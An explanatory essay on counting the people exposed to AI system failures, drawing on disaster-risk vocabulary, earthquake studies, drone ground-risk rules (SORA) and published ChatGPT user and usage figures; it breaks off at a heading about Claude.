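# Estimating how many people are exposed to an AI system's failures

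## Exposure, hazard and vulnerability in a risk estimate

An exposure estimate for an AI system is a count of the people its failures could reach over a stated period. Other fields routinely make such counts. Within minutes of an earthquake, seismologists publish the number of people who felt strong shaking. Before a launch, American rocket operators calculate the casualties it could cause, and drone operators count the people beneath a flight path. There is less data for AI systems. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that we rarely know how many people interact with a given system or how many decisions it automates.

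The vocabulary for these counts comes from disaster research, which divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is a source of possible harm. Exposure is the opportunity for that harm to reach someone. Vulnerability is how likely a person is to be harmed once exposed, and how badly.

### An earthquake in three parts

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrate hazard, exposure and vulnerability with seismic risk. The hazard is the earthquake, with its probability and magnitude. The exposure is the people, buildings and infrastructure in the zone that would shake. Vulnerability depends on building standards, response plans and the availability of shelters. Nobody can prevent the earthquake, but a government can lower exposure by restricting building near a fault, or lower vulnerability by strengthening the houses already there.

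Two earthquakes in 2010 show why it is worth keeping the parts separate. One of magnitude 7.0 struck Port-au-Prince in Haiti and killed more than 200,000 people. One of magnitude 7.1 struck Christchurch in New Zealand and killed nobody. It is tempting to put the whole difference down to poverty and bad buildings. Nic Bhloscaidh, McCloskey and colleagues (2021), in *Do social adaptations increase earthquake resilience?*, object that the two populations also differed greatly in their exposure to strong shaking, and that this has to come out of the comparison first. For 232 deadly earthquakes they took the number of people at each shaking intensity, *d*ₖ, gave each intensity a weight, *w*ₖ, and added up the products:

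*s* = Σ *w*ₖ*d*ₖ

They then predicted deaths from *s* alone and used the ratio of actual to predicted deaths to measure vulnerability. By this measure, Haiti was still more vulnerable than its poverty would suggest, though by less than people commonly suppose. Iran was about as vulnerable as Haiti despite having roughly ten times the income per head, while the Philippines was far less vulnerable than other countries of similar income. The ratio is rough because it is also affected by errors in the shaking estimates. But death tolls alone could not have shown these differences in vulnerability. A count of AI incidents has the same limitation, since it can rise because a system has become more dangerous or because more people use it.

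A count of exposed people also needs a threshold. PAGER, an automatic US Geological Survey (USGS) system described by Earle, Wald and colleagues, estimates how many people experienced each level of shaking in an earthquake. For the magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Virginia in 2011, its table in USGS's *ShakeMap & Related Products* (2015) lists 10,000 people under severe shaking, 23,000 under very strong, 76,000 under strong, about 2.3 million under moderate and 9.6 million under light. The number of people exposed therefore ranges from 10,000, if only severe shaking counts, to about 12 million, if light shaking counts too. An AI estimate also depends on the threshold. For example, far more people will receive a wrong answer from a medical chatbot than a wrong dose.

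### The same split for AI

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, apply hazard, exposure and vulnerability to AI systems and find that different systems are risky for different reasons. A program that looks for skin cancer is worrying mainly because of the hazard, since a missed tumour can kill. A recommender system, which picks the videos or products that a platform shows, does little damage to any one person, but its exposure is high because it influences practically everyone on the platform. Social robots in elderly care reach few people and mostly make harmless social blunders, but they are a concern because the people they serve are vulnerable. In their May 2026 slides, *AI-Related Risk*, Schiaffonati, Chiffi and Zanotti call systems like recommenders "exposure-critical" and note that deepfakes can also become very risky when exposure is high.

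These judgements are not based on headcounts, but they correct a habit of ranking AI systems by their worst single error. They also point to different remedies. An organisation can restrict what a system does, limit how many people use it, or protect the people least able to cope with its mistakes. For general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance, Zanotti and colleagues favour starting with few users and watching what happens. They concede that some risks may appear only at a large scale.

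*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds a fourth component, response. A more serious difficulty is that the components are less independent for AI than for earthquakes. An earthquake does not get stronger when more people move into a city, but the people who misuse an AI product are often among its users, so opening it to more people can raise the hazard as well as the exposure.

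### Who is exposed

Suppose a company develops an assistant that reads applications for housing benefit and drafts a decision on each. A city council buys it, and sixty caseworkers use it to process claims. The company is the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market. The council is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use in a particular setting. The caseworkers are the users, because they interact with it directly. The applicants are third parties, people whom a system can affect although they do not use it. A wrong decision can leave them unable to pay their rent. More specifically, they are decision subjects, because the system informs a decision about them. Their partners and children are also third parties. The council's payment software takes the approved amounts from the assistant, so it is a downstream system, meaning a product,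 service or piece of software that relies on another system's outputs.

Companies sometimes describe such risks only in terms of harm to themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched AI incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator, and examined 951 incidents for which the company had disclosed that type of risk before or after the event. For 365 of them, the relevant passages mentioned only harm to the company, through fines, lawsuits, lost revenue or a damaged reputation.

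The exposed population is the set of distinct people whom a specific failure could reach in a specific period, whether or not it harms them. Suppose an update on 1 March causes the assistant to misread income from self-employment, and the council fixes the fault at the end of the month. Of the city's 250,000 adults who could apply for the benefit, 1,800 do so in March, and 300 of those report self-employed income. These 300 applicants live with 400 partners and children who depend on the same rent, so the exposed population is 700.

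Counting all 250,000 adults who can reach the service would overstate the exposure several hundred times. Counting users would give sixty people, none of whom stands to lose any rent. The number of people harmed will be smaller than 700, and nobody knows it in advance. If caseworkers catch nine faulty drafts in ten, the expected number is about 70. Harm to someone is then close to certain, but each of the 700 has only a one-in-ten chance of it, so it would be wrong to describe the 70 as the people likely to be harmed. An analyst who wants to know how many people are likely to be harmed has to choose a level of probability and count the individuals whose risk exceeds it.

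Disaster agencies call the area a hazard could reach its footprint. *Exposure*, part of the risk index from FEMA, the US emergency agency, shows that how to draw the footprint depends on the hazard. Lightning could strike anywhere in a community, so everyone there counts as exposed. A river floods only certain zones. For tornadoes, FEMA uses the average area that one tornado damages. The benefit fault resembles the flood because it can reach only households with a particular kind of income. An outage of the whole assistant would be closer to lightning, with all 1,800 March applications inside its footprint.

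Labour economists use "AI exposure" for something else, usually the extent to which AI could perform or speed up the tasks in an occupation.

### Units of exposure

Exposure can be measured in people, person-hours, interactions or decisions, and the choice of unit can change which of two systems has the greater exposure. Suppose that in one month a railway's refund chatbot serves a million people, who each send it two three-minute queries. In the same month, a companion chatbot has 50,000 users, who each hold 200 six-minute conversations.

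| Unit (one month) | Refund chatbot | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct people | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Interactions | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Person-hours | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Refund decisions | 400,000 | 0 |

The refund chatbot has twenty times the companion's exposure when measured in people, but only a tenth of it when measured in hours. The right unit depends on how the failure causes harm. A leak of customer records harms each person roughly once, regardless of their hours of use, so exposure to it should be counted in people. Emotional dependence builds up with time, which points to person-hours. Refunds are wrongly refused one decision at a time, so exposure to that failure should be counted in decisions.

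The unit matters again when exposure is the denominator of a rate. If each service has caused 100 recorded harms, the refund chatbot looks much safer per person, with one harm for every 10,000 people against one for every 500 for the other service. Per interaction, it looks five times worse, with one harm in 20,000 against one in 100,000. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general case from automated driving, where a count of crashes is not an estimate of risk until someone defines the exposure behind it. The paper treats the choice of exposure as part of the question under evaluation, not as a correction to add afterwards.

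Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, therefore fixes one unit (a request, session, transaction or decision) before any calculation begins. The expected loss per unit is then a product of three terms:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

Safeguards such as human review affect the middle term. If the benefit assistant errs in one decision in fifty, caseworkers miss one error in five, and a missed error costs a household £200 on average, the expected loss is 80 pence per decision, or £16,000 over 20,000 decisions. Srivastava limits the formula to measurable harms that begin with a failure. Harms from misuse, or from a system working as intended, need separate estimates.

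### Individual and collective risk

Individual risk is the chance that one given person comes to harm. Collective risk is the expected number of people harmed, which is the sum of the individual chances, or *N* × *p* if *N* people each face the same chance *p*. One system can have a lower individual risk than another but a higher collective risk. If a hospital tool exposes 200 patients to a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious injury, the collective risk is 0.2 injuries. If a consumer chatbot exposes 50 million people to a one-in-ten-million chance of serious injury, the collective risk is five injuries. Each patient's risk is ten thousand times that of a chatbot user, but the chatbot is expected to injure 25 times as many people.

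American rules for rocket launches limit both collective and individual risk. The current rule, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, measures collective risk as the expected number of casualties, and guidance from the FAA, the federal aviation regulator, measures individual risk as a probability of casualty. An older version of the rule, which LegalFix reproduces as it stood in 2019, allowed at most 0.0001 expected casualties per launch in total and, for each type of hazard, at most a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of casualty for any member of the public. A launch would therefore reach the collective limit if 100 people bore the maximum individual risk. If a million people bore it, the expected number of casualties would be one, which is 10,000 times the collective limit, even though no one's risk would exceed the individual limit.

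An expected number also doesn't show how harm is spread over time. Five expected injuries a year could mean about five every year, or 5,000 in one year out of a thousand. The second pattern comes from correlated failures, in which one fault affects many people at once. A model that millions of people share could easily fail this way.

### Multiplying by an average share of vulnerable people

Analysts often know how many people a hazard could reach but have little idea how many of them are vulnerable. The usual shortcut is to multiply the exposed population by the vulnerable share of the general population. The World Bank's *One-fifth of the world's population at high risk from climate-related hazards* (Hill, Gorgulu and colleagues, 2025) uses a careful version of this shortcut for the whole world. It counts people as exposed if they live where a severe flood, drought, heatwave or cyclone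 has roughly a 1% or greater chance of striking in a given year. A 1% annual chance comes to 1 − 0.99⁷² ≈ 52% over a 72-year life, so a person right at the threshold has almost an even chance of never experiencing the hazard. People count as highly vulnerable if they fall below a minimum on any of seven measures, including income, schooling, electricity and access to a bank account. By this method, 57% of the world's population (4.5 billion people) was exposed in 2021 and 36% was highly vulnerable. The paper describes the 19% in both groups as at high risk. *Exposure, Vulnerability, and Adaptation to Climate Hazards* (Benschop, Lønborg and Groves, 2026) gives the latest count, 1.5 billion people at high risk in 2024.

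The difficulty is in the overlap. The population maps have cells about 90 metres across, while most of the vulnerability data come from household surveys that describe whole regions. A survey can show that 30% of a province is highly vulnerable, but not whether the poor families are the ones on the flood plain. Hill and colleagues fill the gap with an assumption. In each area they calculate

high risk = *R* + (*E* − *R*) × *v*

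where *E* is the number of exposed people, *R* is the number of exposed people whom maps show to live far from a usable road, and *v* is the share who are vulnerable on any of the survey measures. The multiplication by *v* is valid only if exposed people are as likely to be vulnerable as their neighbours.

In a province of a million people with 400,000 exposed and 300,000 vulnerable (leaving *R* aside), multiplication gives 120,000 people in both groups. The actual number could be anywhere from zero, if none of the vulnerable people live in the exposed places, to 300,000, if all of them do. When Hill and colleagues tried these two extremes in every area, the global figure ranged only from 16% to 23%. The range is narrow because they worked area by area. By their measures, about 90% of people in sub-Saharan Africa are highly vulnerable, compared with under 3% in high-income countries, and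 the overlap can't vary much where nearly everyone or nearly no one is vulnerable. Applying the same extremes once to the world totals of 57% and 36% would have given a range from zero to 36%.

An AI provider that multiplies its users in a country by the national rate of depression, for example, assumes that depression is as common among its users as in the whole population. This has the same weakness as an estimate from the world totals, and the assumption is less plausible than the World Bank's because people often choose products for reasons related to the vulnerability in question. A companion chatbot advertised to lonely people will not attract a cross-section of the public. If an app has a million users and the national rate of a vulnerability is 10%, multiplication gives 100,000 vulnerable users, but if the vulnerability is three times as common among users, there are 300,000. Breaking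 the users down by age, purpose and product improves the estimate, as smaller areas did for the World Bank, provided that the vulnerable share differs between the groups. Measuring vulnerability among the exposed people themselves is more reliable.

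## How drone rules count the people on the ground

A drone operator who wants to inspect power lines or deliver parcels over a town has to work out how many people are underneath and show that the drone is reliable enough to fly over that many. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). Its current version, 2.5, comes from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking of Unmanned Systems (JARUS, 2024), a group of national aviation regulators that works with industry. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted it for European operators in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). SORA applies to drone flights that are too risky to go ahead without permission but don't need the full certification that an airliner does. It also covers collisions with crewed aircraft, which this section discusses only where they change the result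 for people on the ground.

### From a flight plan to an assurance level

The operator begins by drawing three areas. The flight geography is the space in which the drone will fly when everything works. The contingency volume surrounds it, and a drone that strays into this volume is in an abnormal situation, so the crew must bring it back or land it. The ground risk buffer is the surrounding strip of ground where a drone that has left the contingency volume should come down. A simple starting rule makes the buffer as wide as the drone's height above the ground. Together the three areas form the footprint.

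The operator then looks up the highest population density anywhere in the footprint. That density, with the drone's size and top speed, determines the intrinsic ground risk class, on a scale from 1 to 10. A drone up to 3 metres across, flying no faster than 35 metres per second, is in class 4 over small farms, class 6 over suburbs and class 7 over a dense city. An 8-metre drone is one class higher in each place.

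The operator can then subtract one or two points from the class if buildings shelter most of the people below, one or two for restricting when and where the drone flies, one for watching the ground during the flight, and one or two for a device, such as a parachute, that softens the impact. A point usually represents a 90% reduction in risk. JARUS rates each measure both on how much it reduces the risk and on how good the evidence is, and only the lower rating counts. An excellent parachute supported only by the operator's word therefore rates as low, which earns no deduction for parachutes. Sheltering, flight restrictions and ground observation cannot bring the class below the figure for ground that is closed to the public, because no measure can leave fewer bystanders at risk than keeping them all out.

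The final ground class and a similar class for air traffic determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI. At higher levels, the operator has to prove more about the drone's design, its maintenance and the crew's training. At levels I to III, EASA lets national authorities accept the designer's own statement that the drone meets the design requirements. Level IV requires a design verification report from EASA, and levels V and VI require a type certificate.

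Each level also corresponds to a limit on how often the operation may go out of control. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a proposal on how to stop drones from flying away, puts the limit at 10 to the power of minus the SAIL per flight hour, so a level II operation should lose control less than once in a hundred hours. For a 3-metre drone in airspace that crewed aircraft hardly use, and before any deductions, the steps look like this:

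| People per km² | Typical place | Ground risk class | Assurance level | Tolerated loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None uninvolved | Ground closed to the public | 1 | I | 1 in 10 hours |
| Under 5 | Forest, desert | 3 | II | 1 in 100 hours |
| Under 50 | Small farms | 4 | III | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| Under 500 | Homes on one-acre plots | 5 | IV | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| Under 5,000 | Suburbs | 6 | V | 1 in 100,000 hours |
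| Under 50,000 | Dense city | 7 | VI | 1 in 1,000,000 hours |
| Over 50,000 | Large crowds | 8 | Outside SORA | – |

Deductions can greatly change the requirements for a flight. The suburban flight starts in class 6, at level V. If the operator earns one point for sheltering and one for a tested parachute, the flight drops to class 4 and level III. The tolerated rate of lost control then rises a hundredfold, and the designer's statement can replace the type certificate. The operator must check the buffer again, since a drone under a parachute comes down differently.

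### The formula behind the classes

SORA is built around a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. JARUS chose this figure so that drones would pose no more risk to bystanders than crewed aircraft do. The expected number of deaths is a product of four terms:

deaths per flight hour = *L* × *D* × *A* × *P*

*L* is the rate at which the operation loses control, *D* is the number of people per square metre, *A* is the critical area (the patch of ground on which a crashing drone could hit someone) and *P* is the chance that a person it hits will die. In disaster research terms, *L* is the hazard, *D* × *A* is the exposure and *P* is the vulnerability.

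Under the formula, a tenfold change in density usually moves the class by one. If ten times as many people are in the drone's path and the target stays the same, the drone must lose control a tenth as often, and each assurance level represents a tenfold cut in that rate. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) give critical areas of 6.5, 65, 650, 6,500 and 65,000 square metres for the five size categories, so each step up in size also raises the class by about one. Because densities are grouped into bands, however, a rise from 600 to 4,900 people per square kilometre leaves the class unchanged, while a rise from 490 to 510 raises it by one.

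An operator can also calculate the critical area of a particular drone. The standard model treats a person as a cylinder 1.8 metres tall with a radius of 0.3 metres. The drone glides down at an angle of 35 degrees and then slides along the ground until it is too slow to kill. For a drone between 1 and 8 metres across,

*A* = 0.6 × [2*r*(*g* + *s*) + π*r*²]

where *r* is half the wingspan plus the radius of a person, *g* is the horizontal distance the drone covers between head height and the ground, *s* is the length of the dangerous part of the slide, and 0.6 allows for obstacles.

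EASA gives the example of a drone 3.4 metres across with a critical area of 62 square metres. In the gliding model, *r* is 2 metres and *g* is 2.6 metres, so this area implies a dangerous slide of about 20 metres. The drone's width would normally put it in the 8-metre category, which assumes a critical area of 650 square metres. Because 62 is below the 65 square metres allowed for the 3-metre category, the operator can use that category instead, which lowers the drone's ground risk class by one.

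Suppose this drone flies over a suburb with 1,500 people per square kilometre, or an average of 0.093 people in 62 square metres. If everyone the drone hits dies, it can lose control no more than once in 93,000 hours to meet the target. The suburban class requires no more than once in 100,000 hours, which gives 0.93 deaths per million hours, just within the target. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, the top of the same band, the same calculation gives about three deaths per million hours. An operation in the right class could then meet the target only if some of those people were indoors or survived, or if the drone lost control less often than required.

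### When the drone flies away

A drone that goes out of control doesn't always crash nearby. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment* breaks a flyaway into steps: the crew lose control, the drone does not crash inside the footprint, the systems meant to contain it fail, and it flies past the buffer. SORA therefore has a second, larger zone called the adjacent area. It extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. For a drone with a top speed of 35 metres per second, that is 6.3 kilometres.

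For the adjacent area, the operator uses the average density, because a runaway drone could head in any direction and come down at any time. The operator also checks for big outdoor gatherings within a kilometre of the planned operation. These checks determine whether the drone needs low, medium or high containment, which is how reliably it must stop before it leaves the footprint. In an example from JARUS, a 2.5-metre drone at level III has an adjacent area of farms and suburbs that averages between 1,000 and 4,000 people per square kilometre, and low containment is enough because there is no large crowd nearby. An applicant could manipulate the adjacent area by adding land to the flight plan that the drone will never use, and JARUS tells authorities to watch for this.

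### Where people sleep and where they spend the day

All these densities come from maps that mostly show where people live. EASA's *Guidelines on static population density data* (September 2025) recommend a map that the European Commission's research centre made from the 2021 census. The centre divided the population of each square kilometre among 100-metre squares according to the volume of housing in them. The map therefore shows roughly where people would be at night if everyone were at their official address, but most drones will fly by day.

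The census map overstates the risk in residential suburbs when people are away at work, which is an error on the side of caution. It can understate the risk at beaches, parks, railway stations, offices, ports and sports grounds, because they have few or no residents and can appear almost empty on the map when they are full. EASA calls such places "critical land use" and asks each country to assign them a density, which replaces the census figure. They cover less than 2% of the land, but drones probably fly over them more often than that share suggests. EASA did not correct the figures for roads and railways because it thought a special check at every crossing would be too cautious.

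Using one density for every place of the same type is a rough correction. To help countries choose these densities, EASA published estimates from an earlier study of where Europeans spent their days in 2011. Among industrial and commercial sites, the median was 385 people per square kilometre, but one site in twenty had more than 6,436 and the highest had 59,874. For a 3-metre drone, these densities correspond to classes 5, 7 and 8. The study had no usable figure for stations, because its one-kilometre squares also included the dense housing around them, or for beaches, because it did not model all the people who go there. Countries therefore have no estimate to start from when they assign densities to stations and beaches, two of the most obvious problem places.

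Operators can challenge the map's population density. In one example, an operator wants to fly over a southern European beach where the map shows up to 50,000 people per square kilometre. With evidence that the beach is never that full, the operator can have the density corrected. The operator can instead promise to fly only from October to April, to check the weather on non-working days and, if it is sunny, to go and look at the beach. EASA allows a well-supported case of this kind to lower the class by more than the usual two points.

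### The highest density or the average

Because the highest density sets the class, a short stretch of suburb can determine the requirements for a long flight over fields. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, by Cernan, Denele and Markert, reports that operators used to average the density along the route instead. It also reports the objection in SORA's technical annex, which is that an average per flight hour suits crewed aviation, where the people most at risk are passengers exposed for the whole journey. People on the ground are exposed only while the drone is near them, so the hours it spends elsewhere don't reduce their risk.

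An average is also easy to manipulate. If a drone spends six minutes over a town with 4,000 people per square kilometre and 54 minutes over empty land, the average density beneath it is 400, and a 3-metre drone drops from class 6 to class 5. The extra flying over empty land makes the people in the town no safer. *Qualitative and Quantitative Risk Assessment of Urban Airspace Operations* (Sedov, Polishchuk and colleagues, 2021) describes this trick and warns that a low expected death rate, applied blindly, could become a "license to ignore fatalities". The UK CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, gives each grid square on its maps the highest density found within it, so that averaging doesn't hide local concentrations of people.

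Sedov and colleagues also supply the best evidence against relying on SORA's classes alone. They calculated drone routes from a warehouse to a house in the Swedish municipality of Norrköping. Under the version of SORA then in force, every route was in class 6 because all began and ended in densely populated areas. Yet expected deaths per million flight hours ranged from under 0.5 for a long route around the town to over 3 for the straight line. Once an operator has approval for class 6, the rules give it no reason to take the safer route. Sedov and colleagues would keep SORA but add a calculated death rate, and would allow only routes that are the shortest available for their level of risk. Operators would then have a reason to go around the town but couldn't lower their rate by loitering over fields. This requires more computation, but the methods exist. *Quantifying Risk of Ground Impact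 Fatalities for Small Unmanned Aircraft*, for example, estimates the fatality rate almost continuously along the flight path.

The highest density also depends on the size of the squares on the map. Cernan and colleagues describe a flight area whose most crowded square contains one house with five people. If the square is 200 metres by 200, the size recommended for low flights, that comes to 125 people per square kilometre, which puts the area in the band for homes on one-acre plots. SORA's verbal description of "lightly populated" land would fit the area better and would put it one class lower. They propose averaging the busiest squares with their eight neighbours and using the lower class if the average allows it. Averaging can also raise the figure, so they want it to be optional, which would let an operator use it only where it lowers the figure. Two of the three work for a consultancy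 that supports drone projects and the third worked for a drone operator, but their arithmetic is right.

Others object to the classes themselves. Del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov (2025), in *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models*, found that the newer version generally gives higher starting classes, sometimes by three points, although new deductions offset part of the increase. They too work in the drone industry, and they ask for a transition period of a few years. Andrew Shelley's more basic objection, summarised in CUAS Hub's *Ground Risk Model for UAVs*, is that SORA's ground risk keeps rising in cases where the probability of a death does not. Size cut-offs also create odd results. The Drone Industry Association Switzerland told EASA that its calculator made the critical area jump when a drone grew from 1.00 to 1.01 metres. In the busiest airspace,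 the assurance level is VI whatever is on the ground, so counting people more carefully there does not change the level.

### Whether the method would work for AI

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes SORA as a method for uncrewed aircraft only and expects that it would need significant changes even for other new kinds of aviation. AI systems differ from drones even more than those aircraft do. SORA works because several things are true of drones, and each has to be checked separately for AI.

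Drone operators can draw the footprint before take-off because height, speed and battery life limit where a drone can fall. The council with the housing-benefit assistant can identify who is exposed almost as well, since its own records show who has applied. This is much harder for the provider of a general-purpose model, because people paste its answers into emails, lesson plans and computer code, and no physical limit like battery life restricts how far those answers spread. But a drone's footprint also depends partly on the operator's commitment to fly only inside the planned area. A deployer can make a similar commitment by restricting a system to one task, capping the number of users or preventing it from sending anything outside the organisation.

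The three-minute rule for flyaways also corresponds roughly to how long a fault runs before somebody stops it. Faster detection would reduce exposure, just as a smaller footprint would. The council handles 1,800 applications a month, or about 60 a day, so a fault that goes unnoticed for ten days could reach 600 applicants, while one that staff catch within a day could reach 60.

The population map is harder to replace. Census data are public, so a regulator can check an operator's figure against the same map. Nobody has taken a census of the people whom AI systems affect. The closest substitute is the records of providers and deployers, which outsiders rarely see. Account records show who signed up rather than who is affected when something goes wrong, much as census addresses show where people sleep rather than where they are when a drone fails. A teacher with one account may use it to mark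 the work of thirty pupils. A regulator could adapt the correction for beaches and stations by listing the settings in which account numbers are known to be too low, such as schools, clinics and benefit offices, and assigning each a deliberately high figure that a deployer could lower with evidence. The spread among industrial sites suggests how far off such figures would be in individual cases.

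A bigger obstacle is that SORA counts only deaths. JARUS chose them because a death is well defined and the authorities almost always hear of it. This leaves out harm that builds up over time, along with losses of money and privacy, so it would exclude most of what could go wrong with the benefit assistant or a companion chatbot. A family wrongly refused help with its rent may never learn that software misread its income. If most such cases go unrecorded, a regulator can't tell whether a system is meeting a target or missing it by a factor of a hundred. The method suits a delivery robot or a driverless car much better because the harm, as with a drone, is a collision that someone reports.

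Drone rules also separate people who are involved in a flight from those who are not. SORA leaves out the crew and other participants, because they should have given informed consent to the risk, and sets its target for everyone else. AI companies, by contrast, mostly publish counts of users, who are the people involved, and little about third parties. Counting people exposed to the benefit assistant the way SORA does would cover the applicants, while a typical AI usage figure would cover only the caseworkers.

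An AI estimate should include both users and non-users, counted separately, even though drone counts exclude the ground crew. Clicking "accept" on a chatbot's terms of service is not the kind of consent that a ground crew gives after a safety briefing, and even the provider may not know what the failures will be. Users of a companion chatbot can also be the people most at risk from it.

A drone crash hits very few people. Even in a city with 50,000 people per square kilometre, a critical area of 62 square metres contains about three. SORA therefore uses population density rather than the total number of people in the footprint, since a crash is no worse in a bigger town with the same density. Some AI failures are similar, such as a chatbot giving one person a wrong answer, and for these the formula needs little change. The error rate replaces *L*, and the number of people each error reaches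 replaces *D* × *A*. But in a correlated failure, such as a faulty update to a shared model, the critical area in effect grows to fill the footprint, so exposure depends on the total number of people there. A similar problem arises in light shows and other flights with many drones, for which JARUS advises operators to look for faults that could bring all the aircraft down together.

SORA's tenfold bands are probably the easiest part for an AI regulator to adopt. They suit rough data, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two will often still fall in the right band. But the bands are useful to drone operators only because each one is tied to a failure rate, which is itself tied to an agreed number of deaths. To use the bands in the same way, an AI regulator would have to decide how much harm of each kind is acceptable, and a provider whose system reached ten times as many people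 would need some way to show that the system failed a tenth as often.

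## Users: what companies disclose about who uses their models

Users are the easiest exposed group to count, because everything they type passes through the provider's computers. But providers mostly publish counts of accounts and percentages of messages or conversations, and neither directly gives the number of people. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-documented service and probably the largest chatbot.

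### Accounts, active users, conversations and messages

An account is a login, usually an email address with a password. An active user is an account, or sometimes a web browser, that used the service at least once in a stated period. A conversation is one thread of exchanges with the model, and a message is a single entry the user sends.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI calculates its weekly user figure. The company counts distinct email addresses for people who log in and cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a returning browser, for people who don't. Someone with a work address and a private one counts twice, and so does someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in on both a phone and a laptop. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, expect accounts to exceed people "somewhat". If 1.2 billion accounts are active,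 an average of 1.1 accounts per person means 1.09 billion people, while an average of 1.3 means about 920 million.

Shared accounts cause the opposite error. A family may share one login, or a teacher may use one for a whole class. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has found extreme cases of both errors in its own logs and removed the accounts involved. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes networks of automated accounts that acted together to produce search-engine spam, with fewer people than accounts. It also describes a handful of accounts whose owners were reselling access to Claude, which probably had more than one user each.

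People who use AI inside other products are even harder to count. Someone who reads an AI-written summary above a page of search results needs no AI account and may not realise that a model wrote it. The search company could count everyone who saw a summary, everyone who clicked on one, or only the users of its separate chatbot. If a summary is false, everyone who saw it was exposed, so the first count is the right one.

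User totals also depend on the period. If 100 million people each open an app once every four weeks, it has 100 million users over four weeks but only about 25 million in an average week. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares ChatGPT with Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and Claude from the day each launched. Such comparisons are sound only if every company counts over the same period and defines its product in the same way. A reported rise in "usage" may also not mean a rise in users. In 2024 OpenAI announced that usage of its interface for developers had doubled, and the software developer Simon Willison (2024) records the company's later explanation that it meant the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

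### OpenAI's totals

OpenAI's headline figures have not always counted the same thing:

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 200 million | Weekly active users |
| July 2025 | 700 million | Weekly active users on consumer plans, logged in or not |
| February 2026 | 900 million | Weekly active users |
| 31 July 2026 | Over 1 billion | "Active users" of OpenAI's models, with no period given |
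| 6 August 2026 | Over 1 billion | "People" using ChatGPT |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly users |
| Early December 2026 | Over 1.2 billion | Weekly active users, of whom over 100 million pay |

The July 2026 statement, which CTV News quotes, refers to the reach of OpenAI's "models", so it may include products other than ChatGPT. A week later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) described the billion users as a billion people, although the company's researchers had explained why accounts outnumber people. The September figure comes from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), and the December one from the Chinese technology site DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. Because the July figure was given without the period over which users were counted, these announcements don't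 show how fast the number of users grew over the summer.

A figure like 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users is an upper limit on how many people a fault in ChatGPT could reach in a week. Most faults reach far fewer because they affect only one feature, language or kind of question. To narrow the estimate, an analyst needs to know what people use the system for.

### What people do with ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. Software removed names and other identifying details. A language model then sorted each message into categories, using up to ten earlier messages for context, and no researcher read the text. Chatterji and colleagues checked the sorting by comparing the model's decisions with human ones on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share.

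"How People Use ChatGPT" reports that 73% of messages in June 2025 had nothing to do with paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Tutoring or teaching requests made up 10.2% of messages, and computer programming 4.2%. Among users whose first names suggest a gender, the share with typically masculine names fell from about 80% in the first months after ChatGPT's release to 48%.

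The study also shows that messages grew faster than users. Daily messages rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion in June 2025, nearly six times as many, while weekly users rose about three and a half times between August 2024 and July 2025. The average user therefore went from sending roughly 16 messages a week to 26. If every message carried the same small chance of a harmful error, the average user's weekly risk would have risen by about two-thirds without any change in the model.

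The daily totals cover all consumer plans, but the percentages don't. The researchers excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, and users who had opted out of model training, gave their age as under 18, or weren't logged in. They had good privacy reasons for some of these exclusions, but deleted conversations may well be more sensitive than the ones people keep. Multiplying 10.2% by the daily total gives 268 million tutoring messages a day. This is probably too low, because it assumes schoolchildren ask for tutoring no more often than adults do.

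The reported sample size also depends on the unit. OpenAI's announcement described the study as an analysis of 1.5 million conversations. The paper describes one sample of 1.1 million conversations, with one message from each, and another of 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users.

OpenAI has since replaced the one-off study with a regularly updated series. Its *Signals individual data*, last updated on 26 October 2026, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the four plans that individuals usually manage themselves. It excludes enterprise customers and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. These omissions can distort trends. Technical help fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later, and Chatterji and colleagues suspect that programmers had moved to coding agents and other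 tools outside ChatGPT. If so, exposure to faulty AI-written code would have grown while the share of messages seeking technical help fell.

The series now includes data by country, but its published map of adoption shows only how each country ranks in messages per person. Peru was among the countries that rose most in the second quarter of 2026, but a Peruvian regulator can't work out from that how many Peruvians use ChatGPT.

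### What people do with Claude

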